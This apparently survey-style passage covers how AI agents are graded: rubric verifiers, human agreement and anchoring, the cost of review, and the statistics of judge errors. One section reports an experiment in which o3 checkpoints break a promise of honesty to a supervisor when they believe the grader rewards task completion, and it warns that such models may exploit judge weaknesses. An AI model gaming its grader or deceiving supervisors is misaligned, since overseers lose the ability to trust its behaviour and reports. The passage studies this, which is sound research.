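Some tasks have no end state that a program could compare with an answer key. A company may ask an agent for a market report, a financial model or advice on its refund policy, and many answers could be good. Evaluators often grade such work with a rubric, a list of criteria that a judge marks as met or unmet. The score is usually a weighted total of these marks.

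A rubric for a report on refunds might require that it give March's total to within 1%, that its chart match its table, and that its recommendation follow from the data. A program could check the total if it could locate the figure, but assessing the recommendation takes judgement. Teams can also combine program checks with rubrics. *One Success Isn't Reliability* checks the final database in all 507 of its tasks, and in 30 of them it also applies rubric criteria to the agent's reply, such as whether the reply contains a required disclosure or keeps information confidential.

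*Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, November 2026) tested how accurately models apply rubrics. An agent attempted each of 24 investment-banking tasks once, producing files such as spreadsheets and slide presentations. Tasks of this kind take a banker about five hours. Experts had written a rubric for each task, with a median of 104 criteria per rubric and 2,464 in total. Two bankers independently judged every criterion and agreed on 92.1% of them (kappa 0.82). A senior reviewer then settled the disagreements and corrected other labels where necessary.

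The researchers compared four verifiers, systems that use a model to judge the criteria. They repeated the comparison on 396 criteria from personal assistant tasks, such as managing a calendar or sending messages.

| Verifier | What it works from | Wrong verdicts, banking | Wrong verdicts, personal assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf | The original files and the agent's tools | 9.2% | 5.3% |
| Archipelago | Text extracted from the files that changed | 10.3% | 21.8% |
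| AutoRubric | The record of the run, without the files | 11.1% | 7.6% |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | Files, inspected in a fixed sequence of steps | 18.5% | 19.8% |

Gandalf, the researchers' own system, has an error rate on the banking tasks close to the 7.9% of criteria on which the two bankers disagreed, though it would still get nine or ten verdicts wrong on a rubric of median length. The published figures imply that it wrongly passed about 13% of the unmet criteria and wrongly failed about 7% of the met ones. These error rates are much lower than for most judges in the earlier sections, but the tasks are different, and a judge using a rubric answers many narrow questions instead of one broad one.

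On banking tasks, Gandalf was only slightly more accurate than Archipelago, but it cost about a fifth as much with the same model. Its accuracy advantage was much larger on the personal-assistant tasks, where the evidence was often in a calendar or a list of sent messages instead of a document. AutoRubric also did well there, because a record of the run shows whether the agent sent a message. The researchers have not released the personal-assistant data, so nobody else can check that result.

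Gandalf was wrong almost as often on one kind of factual question as on matters of taste. It misjudged 15.4% of criteria that required tracing a value from one part of the work to another and 16.1% of those about visual style, compared with 4.8% of those about a stated figure. Across all four verifiers, error rates on the tracing criteria ranged from 14% to 29%. A program could check some of these values if the agent had to put each one in a known place.

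Newer models were not always better judges. Gandalf's F1 score for unmet criteria, where 1 is perfect, was 0.883 with GPT-5.4-Mini but 0.849 with GPT-6.1-Sol. Written guidance on banking conventions made one judge stricter but no more accurate overall. The judge found more of the unmet criteria but also rejected more criteria that the agent had met. The researchers think the guidance had little to add because many criteria already state the expected value.

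A rubric therefore moves much of the judgement from the grader to the expert who writes it. If a criterion requires a figure "within ±5% of $102.1bn", the grader mostly has to find the right number. For open research or advice, the expert may not know the right conclusion in advance, and a report can meet every criterion and still miss the most important point. Dücker and colleagues measured whether verifiers applied the criteria correctly, not whether the criteria covered everything that makes the work good.

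### Which parts of the process a program can grade

A program can grade a step when the rule concerns something the system records, such as which call came first, which order it affected, what a tool returned, or how much the agent paid and to whom. Such rules cover many of the faults with the most direct consequences, including the refund without an eligibility check. Once someone has written these rules down, a model judge has no obvious advantage over a program in applying them.

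Developers can also make more of the process checkable by replacing free text with records that a program can read. GPT-5 could not have passed on the false Gold membership if the software had copied the membership level from the profile into the handover note. A confirmation button tied to one reservation would show whether the customer had agreed to cancel it.

Free text will still matter in most conversations. In the flagged airline runs from Cao and colleagues, the most common violation was misstating the policy, and recognising a misstatement requires understanding both the policy and the agent's paraphrase of it. Sharma and colleagues suggest testing rules with a program where possible and sending a model only the rules that depend on meaning.

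Whether a permitted step was useful, such as searching for an order by email address, is also a matter of judgement.

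## Human checking and how far people agree

When no program can answer a question about a run, researchers ask people. A judge's "error" then means a disagreement with those people, and many of the error rates for step judges measure this. People are a sensible reference because they can visit the website the agent used, discuss what a policy means and explain their reasons. But they also overlook things and read rules differently, so the value of their labels depends partly on how often a second person would give the same labels.

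### How often two people give the same label

Two of the best-known agreement figures are almost identical but measure different things. Fan and colleagues had two experts give every step one of three labels, and report 89.1% agreement. Lù and colleagues report 89.3% agreement on whether the agent reached its goal in a whole web run, a yes-or-no question. Only the GPT-4o agent's runs on WebArena, about 100 of the 1,302, had a second annotator. The 89.3% does not cover the other four benchmarks, or the questions about side effects and loops.

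Rosset and colleagues found less agreement when they built CUAVerifierBench, a set of 246 labelled web runs. Outside annotators hired through the company Browserbase labelled 106 of the runs for both outcome and process. The table also includes figures from two 2026 papers. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* covers agents that operate phones. In *LongRCA Bench*, by Zhang, Feng and colleagues, people looked for the cause of failure in long runs.

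| Source | Question | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | Was this step correct, neutral or wrong? | 89.1% | 0.77 |
| Lù and colleagues | Did the agent reach the goal? | 89.3% | about 0.78 |
| *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* | Did the agent succeed? | 88.4% | about 0.77 |
| Rosset and colleagues | Did the user get what they wanted? | 79.6% | 0.57 |
| Rosset and colleagues | Did the agent work well? | 72.8% | 0.45 |
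| Zhang and colleagues | Which step caused the failure? | 40.3% | – |

The two approximate kappas are estimates that assume each annotator passed about as many runs as the final labels do.

The Browserbase annotators also scored each run against a list of criteria. When the threshold for good work was 80% of the points, two annotators agreed on only 68.9% of runs, with a kappa of 0.36. Rosset and colleagues conclude that judging process is more subjective than judging outcome, and other studies suggest the same. In *ATBench* (2026), three people labelled 50 unsafe runs. They matched the final labels 80% to 88% of the time on what harm the agent caused, but only 60% to 72% of the time on how it had failed. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) reports that people agree more easily on failures that leave concrete evidence, such as code that contradicts the agent's report, than on failures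 in the agent's thinking.

Finding the cause of a failure is harder still. Runs in LongRCA Bench average 156 recorded steps, and 38.1% of annotator pairs chose steps more than 20 apart. Li and colleagues reached a kappa of 0.73 when they labelled the critical error in coding runs for CodeTracer. But they labelled the runs themselves, with a reference solution and access to the environment, and each annotator handled all the runs for a given task.

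High raw agreement can also come from easy cases. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), two people agreed on whether an agent had completed its task in 98.6% of one model's runs and 97.7% of another's. Kappa was lower for the first model (0.86) than for the second (0.88), because chance alone would produce about 90% agreement on the first model's runs and 81% on the second's.

### Agreement is easier to raise than accuracy

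In pilot studies, Fan and colleagues found that annotators often disagreed about steps in GAIA and τ²-Bench runs. They responded with a tutorial, a qualifying test, official solutions and reference labels from three models, in addition to the error-propagation rule. These measures make labels more consistent, and some should also make them more accurate, since an official solution can reveal a mistake an annotator would have missed.

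But if the official solution is wrong, it can lead both annotators to the same wrong label. In the airline task with the faulty total, for example, two annotators who trusted the answer key would both wrongly fail an agent for telling the customer $708 instead of $1,628. A convention for doubtful cases, such as marking every empty search as neutral, can also raise agreement without making the labels more accurate.

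Researchers can also raise agreement by removing difficult cases. *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.84 among three annotators who labelled single actions, after another annotator had removed uninformative ones, such as waiting or clicking on an empty area. Zhang and colleagues dropped 60 of the 1,200 runs they reviewed for LongRCA Bench, some because nobody could resolve the ambiguity. Removing such cases makes the reference labels cleaner, but a judge in real use has to grade ambiguous runs too.

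These agreement figures don't measure the accuracy of the final labels. Fan, Lù and their colleagues had annotators discuss their disagreements, which probably made the final labels better than either person's first labels. But discussion can't fix a mistake that both people made, because nobody notices it. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* found other faults in TRAIL's human labels. Annotators sometimes marked an error at the tool call and sometimes at the model's message, even for related problems, and some of their written reasons contradicted the text they had marked. Because of these faults, a judge's correct answer can be scored as wrong.

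### When people see a model's answer first

Showing annotators a model's labels gives them a starting point, but they may then accept answers they would not have chosen themselves, an effect psychologists call anchoring. The clearest measurement of it comes from outside agent research. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 paid online workers assign themes to quotes from community conversations, mostly about health and vaccines. Only some of the workers saw labels suggested by GPT-4.

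A majority of five workers chose only 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had assigned when they worked without suggestions, compared with 81% to 87% when they saw suggestions. GPT-4's F1 score against the workers' labels rose from 0.47 without suggestions to 0.79 with them, although GPT-4's own labels had not changed. Workers took 54 seconds per annotation without suggestions and 66 to 79 seconds with them, though an extra question about the suggestions may explain the increase.

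Themes in a conversation are more open to interpretation than the amount of a refund, and experts may resist suggestions better than online workers do. The experiment still shows why agreement between two people means less if both saw the same suggestions. In *Failure as a Process* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 drafted labels for failed coding runs, and two people then reviewed each run and settled every label. Their agreement (kappas of 0.78 to 0.94) is among the highest for agent runs, but some of it may come from the shared draft.

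Fan and colleagues checked whether their annotators had anchored on labels from DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The annotators had seen these labels but were told to verify every step independently. A separate group labelled 100 of the runs without seeing the models' labels, and its labels matched the original ones on 84.06% of steps. Fan and colleagues conclude that the models' labels mainly made the work easier and introduced little bias.

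That may be true, but the 84% can't establish it. Agreement would be lower without the models' labels whether those labels had helped people find the right answer or led them to the same wrong one. Comparing the new group's labels with the models' labels would be more informative. If the new group agreed with the models much less often than the original annotators did, the models had influenced the original labels.

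The judges' scores are better evidence against strong anchoring. The final labels matched those of each of the three models shown to annotators on only 66.9% to 72.1% of steps, but matched those of Gemini 3 Flash Preview, which the annotators never saw, on 81.6%. If people had mostly copied what they saw, the three models should have scored higher than Gemini. Showing three models may also have reduced anchoring, because they often disagreed. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that several alternatives might influence people less than a single set of suggestions.

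The simplest precaution is to collect a person's judgement before showing them the model's. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of text labelling, does this, and in several cases the model had found something that people had overlooked. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) had a second person label a sample without seeing the earlier labels, and it reports agreement between people separately from agreement between a person and a model. That distinction matters because models can agree with each other and still be wrong. Two models that labelled the same runs in *Annotrace* agreed 91% of the time, with a kappa of 0.82, but they may have made the same mistakes.

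### The best case for a model judge

Rosset and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, make the strongest claim that a model can replace a human grader. They report that their Universal Verifier, which grades agents that operate websites, agrees with people as often as people agree with each other.

The verifier first writes a list of criteria from the task, before seeing the run. In early versions, a single model call both wrote and scored the criteria, and it tended to write ones that fitted what the agent had done. The criteria must also cover only what the user requested. One task was to find a concert on Eventbrite and songs by its performers on Spotify. An older version added three criteria for ticket information and links, so the agent got five of nine points and failed. Without them, it got five of six and passed. Some criteria are conditional. For example, the price of a window seat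 counts only if a suitable flight exists.

The verifier then rates how relevant each screenshot is to each criterion and keeps the most relevant screenshots for each. This helps it find a decisive screen in the middle of a long run. It scores the criteria once from the agent's text and again with the screenshots, because a difference between the two scores can expose an invented claim. In one run, the agent reported that an image-captioning model had improved by 6.2% on a standard measure, but the page it had opened gave 2.8%. A separate pass checks for unrequested side effects, such as putting a product in the basket when the user only wanted to compare delivery costs.

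The process score is the share of available points the agent earned. The outcome verdict is a separate yes-or-no judgment of whether a reasonable user would consider the task done.

Rosset and colleagues compared their verifier with the judges from two earlier projects, WebVoyager and WebJudge. They also tested both judges with GPT-5.2, the model their verifier uses. Each cell of the table gives two figures for outcomes, the first for 140 runs labelled by in-house experts and the second for the 106 Browserbase runs.

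| Judge and model | Kappa | Wrong passes | Wrong fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 0.64 / 0.58 | 1% / 8% | 32% / 31% |
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 0.31 / 0.13 | 45% / 60% | 24% / 12% |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 0.43 / 0.36 | 10% / 28% | 44% / 18% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 0.44 / 0.26 | 22% / 40% | 33% / 12% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 0.33 / 0.31 | 7% / 26% | 57% / 29% |

On process, the verifier's kappa was 0.59 on the in-house runs and 0.43 on the Browserbase runs. In the in-house set, it wrongly passed 4% of the runs with poor process and wrongly failed 24% of the rest. In the Browserbase set, those rates were 20% and 29%.

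Using GPT-5.2 made the older judges stricter, so they passed less faulty work but rejected more sound work. WebVoyager's kappa improved, but neither judge came close to the Universal Verifier. Rosset and colleagues therefore credit the verifier's design for its advantage. Its low rate of wrong passes, however, also depends heavily on GPT-5.2. When they tested it with GPT-4o on the in-house runs, it wrongly passed 36% of the failures and its kappa fell to 0.53. When all the judges used GPT-5.2, the verifier passed less faulty work than the older judges on both sets of runs. It rejected less sound work than they did on the in-house runs, but more on the Browserbase runs.

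The in-house results are probably somewhat optimistic because the verifier's designer spent three weeks and 32 experiments improving it against those same runs. Only about 59 of the 246 runs were failures, so a judge that wrongly passed none of them could still have a true error rate of up to 6% on failed runs. All the runs came from one small agent, Fara-7B, and a more capable agent might make mistakes that are harder to spot.

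### Did the verifier correct people or sway them?

The Browserbase annotators first judged each run without the verifier's verdict, then saw the verdict and scores and stated whether they agreed. The outcome kappa of 0.58 uses the labels they gave after seeing the verdict. Rosset and colleagues compare it with the kappa between annotators, which was 0.57 before they saw the verdict and 0.53 afterwards.

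The verifier's outcome kappa against the first set of labels was 0.39, compared with a kappa of 0.57 between people. The counts below, calculated from the published rates, show what changed.

| | Before people saw the verdict | After |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that people passed | 29 | 17 |
| … of which the verifier passed | 11 | 11 |
| Runs that people failed | 77 | 89 |
| … of which the verifier passed | 4 | 4 |

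The verifier's verdicts stayed the same, but its rate of wrong fails fell from 62% to 35% because people now agreed with 12 more of its fail verdicts. The older judges did not have this advantage, since the annotators never saw their verdicts.

Individual annotators changed 34 (16.6%) of their outcome judgements. Of these changes, 31 were from success to failure, and 33 were towards the verifier's verdict. Annotators would produce this pattern whether they were correcting mistakes or anchoring on the verifier's verdict.

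One annotator's account suggests that at least some of the changes were corrections. In one task, the agent had to find the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. It set the filters correctly, and the annotator trusted the result until the verifier flagged a cheaper car in the same list, which anyone can confirm from the screenshot. In another task, the agent found several UPS locations and listed services that such places usually offer. The annotator accepted this at first, then noticed that the screenshots showed none of those services. The verifier may have led the annotator to apply a stricter standard here, since the services could well have been available.

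People still passed six runs that the verifier had failed, so they didn't simply defer to it. But the second stage asked them to agree or disagree with a verdict, which may encourage agreement more than asking for a fresh label would.

A better test would show people some deliberately wrong verdicts with plausible reasons, as Brown and colleagues did with model judges. If people rejected the wrong verdicts and accepted the right ones, the verifier would be correcting them. Some people would change their minds on a second look anyway, so a control group could review the cases again without seeing a verdict. A third person could settle the cases where people changed their minds, without knowing which verdict came from the machine. The two-stage study had none of these controls.

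The verifier wrongly failed 35% of the successful runs if every label change was a correction, and 62% if every change was anchoring. Its rate of wrong passes was about 5% with either set of labels, so a team can trust its passes more than its fails.

On process, the verifier's kappa with the annotators was 0.43 even before they saw its scores, which is within the range of 0.36 to 0.45 between annotators. This supports the claim of parity, but the annotators had the verifier's list of criteria from the start, which probably brought their judgements closer to the verifier's.

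### Agreeing with people is not the same as being right

The verifier matched 79% of the outcome labels that annotators gave before seeing its verdicts, which is about the same raw agreement as between two annotators (79.6%). But the verifier marked 91 of the 106 runs as failures, and a judge that marked every run as a failure would have matched 73% of the labels. This is why the verifier's kappa was so much lower.

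Even equal kappas would not show that the verifier is accurate. If two people are each right 90% of the time and make unrelated mistakes, they agree on 82% of yes-or-no questions. A perfect judge would agree with each of them 90% of the time, so it would appear to be wrong on one question in ten. If people tend to make the same mistakes, such as missing the cheaper Porsche, they agree more often without being more accurate. A judge graded against their answers then scores higher if it also misses the cheaper car than if it notices it.

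Rosset and colleagues found signs of labelling mistakes in AgentRewardBench. An expert re-examined 30 runs that Lù and colleagues' annotators had labelled successful, and considered eight of them failures. In one, the agent had to open the item pictured with a desktop screenshot, but it chose one with a phone screenshot.

With only 30 runs, the true share of wrong labels could be between 12% and 46%. The expert applied the Universal Verifier's guidelines, so some of the eight labels counted as wrong may reflect a stricter standard rather than annotator error. The check also covered only runs labelled successful, so it could not find successful runs that people had wrongly labelled as failures. But if about a quarter of these labels are wrong, some of the judges' apparent errors on this benchmark are the annotators' errors, and some judgments counted as correct repeat the annotators' mistakes.

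### What human review costs

Reviewing a single run typically takes about half an hour:

- *TRAIL* (2025) paid annotators $12.66 per run for 30 to 40 minutes of work, or roughly $19 to $25 an hour.
- For *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), which introduced Who&When, three annotators spent a total of 84 hours on 184 runs, or about 27 minutes of work per run. Each was uncertain about 15% to 30% of the labels.
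- *Counsel* needed about 20 minutes for a τ-bench run and 30 for a data-science run, although its annotators only checked errors that a model judge had already flagged.

*Counsel* also gives about two hours for SWE-bench runs, citing *TRAIL*, but *TRAIL*'s ethics statement gives 30 to 40 minutes per run.

Longer runs make human review much more expensive. The Who&When runs average 22 steps, so annotators spent about 75 seconds per step. At that pace, a LongRCA run of average length would take over three hours and cost roughly $60 to $80 at *TRAIL*'s rates. Having two people label all 1,140 runs would take more than 7,000 hours combined. These estimates are rough, because people may skim repetitive steps and the datasets count steps differently. LongRCA Bench can count several tool calls in one agent message as separate steps.

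Researchers already use models to reduce the human work of labelling long runs. *Failure as a Process* covers 1,794 coding runs with more than 63,000 steps, and it used model drafts because labelling everything by hand would have cost too much. For LongRCA Bench, 22 students labelled the runs using model-written summaries, and only 294 runs had more than one annotator at the main stage. The summaries gave no opinion on the cause of the failure, but they could still have influenced where the students looked.

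Longer runs also take more work for a model judge to grade, though its calls can run in parallel. The Universal Verifier made 65 model calls to grade one typical run, 47 of them to rate the run's 47 screenshots. Building such a judge also takes skilled work. Rosset and colleagues had an AI research agent try to write the verifier's prompts from scratch, and the agent reached about 70% of the human designer's quality in 5% of the time. When it started from the designer's finished prompts, it improved on them.

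Teams can save time by having people check only the errors a judge flags, as *Counsel* does. Its annotators could confirm or reject those errors, but they did not look for errors the judges missed. To estimate how many errors a judge misses, people also have to review some runs it passed.

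## What grading errors do to a score, and how far they can be corrected

A team may use a judge's grades to report an agent's success rate, rank agents, pick the best of several attempts, or train a model. Wrong passes and wrong fails harm each use differently, and human labels can correct only some of the harm.

### How errors squeeze and distort scores

Let p be an agent's true success rate, s the share of sound runs that the judge passes, and w the share of faulty runs that it wrongly passes. The judge's pass rate, q, is then

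q = ps + (1 − p)w

Rosset and colleagues found that one older judge of web agents passed 76% of successful runs (s = 0.76) and 45% of failed runs (w = 0.45). With this judge, an agent that succeeds in 40% of its runs gets a score of 0.40 × 0.76 + 0.60 × 0.45, or 57.4%. An agent that succeeds in 60% gets 63.6%, so a real difference of 20 points shrinks to 6.2 points in the scores.

The formula can also be written as q = w + p(s − w). With this judge, an agent that always fails still scores 45% (w), and a perfect agent scores 76% (s). The measured difference between any two agents is s − w, or 0.31, times the true difference, so a team needs about ten times as many runs to detect it. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that an imperfect judge overrates weak agents and underrates strong ones. With these error rates, the judge overrates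 agents whose true success rate is below about 65% and underrates those above it.

The better agent still scores higher, provided that s and w are the same for both. But suppose the judge favors related models and wrongly passes 55% of their faulty runs, an invented figure. If two agents both succeed half the time, the unrelated one then scores 60.5% and the related one 65.5%. A related agent that succeeds 40% of the time scores 63.4%, almost the same as an unrelated agent that succeeds 60% of the time.

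A judge that agrees closely with human labels can still rank agents in the wrong order. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, point out that a judge whose verdicts are right 90% of the time could overstate one agent's success rate by 10 points and understate another's by 10. That level of accuracy therefore guarantees the right order only for agents whose success rates are more than 20 points apart.

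They also describe a case in which the ranking reverses completely. A judge grades yes-or-no questions by comparing each answer with its own, and every model correctly answers all the questions the judge does, plus some the judge gets wrong. The judge marks those extra correct answers as wrong, so the best model gets the lowest score.

### Errors over many steps

Small error rates add up when a judge grades every step. If it wrongly flags 5% of sound steps, and the flags are independent, a flawless 20-step run has a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of getting no flags. A team that failed every run with a flag would therefore reject almost two thirds of its flawless runs. Failing only runs with at least two flags would let 74% of the flawless ones pass, but it would also pass a run whose only flag marks a serious fault.

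Real errors tend to cluster because they share a cause. A judge that treats empty searches as mistakes may flag five steps in a run with many searches and none in a run without any. A 5% error rate means one false flag per 20-step run on average. If the flags always came in fives, 80% of clean runs would have none, compared with 36% if errors were independent. The rejected runs would then mostly be those that needed many searches, which could make an agent look bad at one kind of task.

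When a judge's errors cluster, it is also more likely to miss a faulty run entirely. If its misses were independent, a judge that catches 70% of faulty steps would catch at least one of three in a run 97% of the time. But if all three steps break the same policy clause, a judge that misreads the clause will probably miss them all, so its chance of catching the run stays near 70%. A team therefore can't work out the error rate for runs from the error rate for steps, and has to measure both.

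### When faults are rare

As the first section showed, a judge's flags become less reliable when faults are rare. If 5% of runs are faulty, a judge that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 10% of sound runs is right in about a third of its flags. In 1,000 runs, it flags 45 of the 50 faulty ones and 95 of the 950 sound ones. People would need about 47 hours to review all 140 flagged runs.

Catching more faults would barely improve the reliability of the judge's flags. Even if it found all 50, only 34% of its flags would be correct. Halving the rate at which it wrongly flags sound runs would raise the share of correct flags to 49%, and reaching 90% would require cutting that rate to about 0.5%.

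Confirming such a low rate of false flags takes a lot of data. Even after 100 clean runs without a flag, the true rate for Mohammadi's step judge could be as high as 3.6%. At that rate, if 5% of runs were faulty, only 55% of its flags would be right. Showing that the rate is below about 0.5% would take roughly 700 clean runs without a flag.

If a second judge with the same error rates reviewed the 140 flagged runs and its mistakes were independent of the first judge's, it would confirm the flags on about 40 faulty runs and only nine or ten sound ones, so 81% of the confirmed flags would be right. Asking the same judge again would help much less, because it would mostly repeat its verdicts, right or wrong. Im's judge did so on 98.2% of runs.

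### How much another judge adds

Averaging the scores of several judges removes some of their random error, but only the part they don't share. If n equally reliable judges make errors with a correlation of r between each pair, their average is as precise as that of this many independent judges:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Five judges whose errors have a pairwise correlation of r = 0.5 count as about 1.7 independent judges. A hundred count as just under two, and adding more can never raise the equivalent number above 1/r. The calculation leaves out any bias that all the judges share, which averaging doesn't reduce.

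Different judges can make many of the same errors. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, used published verdicts by eight model judges on answers to 500 mathematics problems. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers were marked correct by at least six of the eight judges.

Taking a majority vote among judges can raise the rate of wrong passes as well as lower it, because the vote favors whichever verdict each judge is more likely to give. If each judge has a 30% chance of accepting a particular wrong answer, independent of the others, a majority of nine accepts it 10% of the time. But if the answer is so plausible that each judge has a 70% chance of accepting it, the majority accepts it 90% of the time.

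In Iyengar's tests on mathematics problems, replacing one call to a randomly chosen judge with a majority vote of nine such calls raised acceptance of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, but also raised acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%. Using the votes to select answers gave almost no benefit. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same change cut acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter, and the share of questions with a correct final answer rose by 1.2 to 4.8 percentage points. Whether voting helps depends on the judges and the task, so a team has to test it on labelled cases.

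A few human labels may reduce error more than many extra judges. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, a project at the National University of Singapore, used five human-labelled datasets to estimate and correct the judges' biases. With this correction, the largest error in estimating a model's quality was 1.2%, about half that of the best 14-model ensemble.

### Picking the best of many attempts

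Teams also use judges to select answers, by having an agent retry a task until the judge accepts an attempt. Suppose the agent gets 20% of attempts right, and the judge accepts 90% of right attempts and 10% of wrong ones. Each attempt then has an 18% chance of being right and accepted and an 8% chance of being wrong and accepted, so an accepted answer is right with probability 0.18/0.26, or 69%. Allowing more attempts raises the chance that the judge accepts one, but doesn't make the accepted answer more likely to be right.

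This calculation assumes that all tasks are equally hard. If the agent instead succeeds 40% of the time on half the tasks and never on the other half, its average is still 20%, but repeated attempts now do harm:

| Attempts allowed | Equal tasks: solved | Equal tasks: accepted answers that are right | Mixed tasks: solved | Mixed tasks: accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 69% | 18% | 69% |
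| 5 | 54% | 69% | 40% | 60% |
| 20 | 69% | 69% | 43% | 46% |

When a task is impossible, each attempt gives the judge another chance to accept a wrong answer, and after 20 attempts it has accepted at least one in 88% of cases.

The limit applies to any imperfect check, including a program. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, had models generate solutions to short programming problems until one passed the original tests, then checked that solution with a much larger set of tests. Some weaker models could not match the accuracy of a single attempt by GPT-4o, however many attempts they made, because too many of the solutions that passed were wrong. When wrong solutions were penalized, the best number of attempts was often below ten, and zero for some weak models, even leaving compute aside.

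With only one attempt, a judge can't improve the selection because it can only reject. In Iyengar's example from SWE-bench Verified, one agent fixed 32.5% of the software faults in a single attempt. Filtering its work through a model judge cut this to 25.1%, because the judge rejected good fixes and had no other attempts to choose from. A strict judge helped only when there were about four or more attempts.

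Better checks help more than additional weak ones. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding*, chose among 64 candidate programs by running them on test inputs and comparing their outputs. On problems from the USA Computing Olympiad, 16 inputs from the official tests worked much better than 64 random ones, because most random inputs don't trigger the unusual cases in which a wrong program fails.

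### Training a model against its grader

Training on a grader's verdicts is also a form of selection, but it changes the model. Bad work that the grader passes earns the same reward as good work, so the model can learn to produce more of it. The grader's wrong-pass rate may then be higher after training than before.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models come to pursue the grader's approval itself. The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training, and trained two copies of each version on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other, these preferences were reversed. In the test, the model had promised its supervisor that it would be honest, and could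 finish a coding task only by breaking that promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version depended far more on its beliefs about what the grader would reward. The experiment tested one model in an artificial dilemma and didn't measure how often wrong work passes in ordinary training. But a model that acts on such beliefs has a reason to exploit a judge's weaknesses once it learns of them, and its good behaviour during grading is weaker evidence of how it behaves when nobody is grading.

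### Working back to the true rate

A team that knows s and w can solve the first equation for the true success rate:

p = (q − w) / (s − w)

For the agent with a score of 57.4%, the correction gives (0.574 − 0.45) / (0.76 − 0.45), which is 40% again. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 for medical screening tests, and Lee and colleagues apply it to model judges.

But nobody knows s and w exactly. The table shows how a five-point error in the team's estimate of w affects the score of an agent with a true success rate of 40%.

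| Estimate of w | Weak judge (s = 0.76, w = 0.45) | Strong judge (s = 0.90, w = 0.10) |
|---|---|---|
| Five points too low | 48% | 44% |
| Correct | 40% | 40% |
| Five points too high | 28% | 36% |

The correction divides by s − w, so the closer s and w are, the more it magnifies any error. Measuring the weak judge's w to within five percentage points, at 95% confidence, would take about 380 faulty runs with human labels.

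Lee and colleagues give a formula for the margin of error that combines the uncertainty in q, s and w. With 100 sound and 100 faulty labelled runs and unlimited judged runs, the corrected score of 40% has a margin of about 22 points either way with the weak judge and 5 points with the strong one. Labelling 200 random runs by hand and ignoring the judge would give a margin of 7 points, so using the weak judge makes the estimate less precise than using no judge.

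Their paper mentions that about 200 labels can give an interval less than 10 points wide, but its example is unusually easy. The judge passes 30% of faulty runs and passed 30% of all runs, so the corrected success rate is zero and the interval can't extend below zero. For an agent that succeeds half the time, the same formula and number of labels give an interval about 18 points wide.

Lee and colleagues also worked out when this correction beats using the labels directly. A judge that is equally accurate on sound and faulty runs must be right at least 85% of the time, even in the best case, where the agent succeeds half the time. They tested seven judges on people's votes between chatbot answers, and none was good enough, though GPT-4.1 mini was good enough on an easier benchmark.

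### Prediction-powered inference

Another method, prediction-powered inference, uses a sample labeled by people to measure the error in the judge's pass rate, then subtracts it. Suppose the judge passes 57.4% of 10,000 runs. People label a random 200 of them and pass 41%, while the judge passed 58% of the same 200. The judge's rate on the sample was 17 points too high, so the estimate for all the runs is 40.4%.

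This method doesn't divide by s − w, so a poor judge harms the estimate less. A refined version also gives the judge's verdicts less weight when they correlate less with the human labels. If the judge is useless, the estimate uses only the human labels.

Dorner and colleagues show that the judge can multiply the effective number of human labels by at most 1 / (1 − c²), where c is the correlation between its verdicts and the truth. This limit holds however many runs the judge grades.

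| Judge | Agent's true success rate | 200 human labels are worth at most |
|---|---|---|
| Weak (s = 0.76, w = 0.45) | 40% | 221 |
| Strong (s = 0.90, w = 0.10) | 40% | 541 |
| Strong (s = 0.90, w = 0.10) | 90% | 328 |

The strong judge helps less with the better agent because that agent rarely fails. In 100 runs, the judge rejects nine of the ten faulty runs but also nine of the 90 sound ones, so half its rejections are wrong.

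Dorner and colleagues proved that if a judge's verdicts are right no more often than the agent succeeds, no unbiased method can use them to cut the number of human labels needed by more than half. In their tests on exam questions and chat answers, the number fell by more than half only when leading models graded a much weaker one.

Judges can still be useful for some agents despite the limit. The strong judge in the table is right 90% of the time and the agent only 40%, so the limit doesn't apply, and the labels can be as informative as a set 2.7 times as large without a judge. The limit may also not apply when checking the work is much easier than doing it. With a judge that makes half as many mistakes as the agent, the labels could be as informative as a set up to four times as large. The limit matters most for agents that have almost mastered a task, which are often the ones developers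 want to compare.

### When the error rates change

Both methods assume that the human labels are right. Prediction-powered inference also needs those labels to come from a random sample of the runs under evaluation. If a team instead reuses labels from an agent that succeeded 60% of the time, it will find that the weak judge's score was 3.6 points too high. The judge gives the agent with a true success rate of 40% a score of 57.4%, so subtracting 3.6 points leaves about 54%. The formula with s and w would still give 40%, since it allows the success rate to change. But it requires s and w to stay the same, and several studies show that they often don't.

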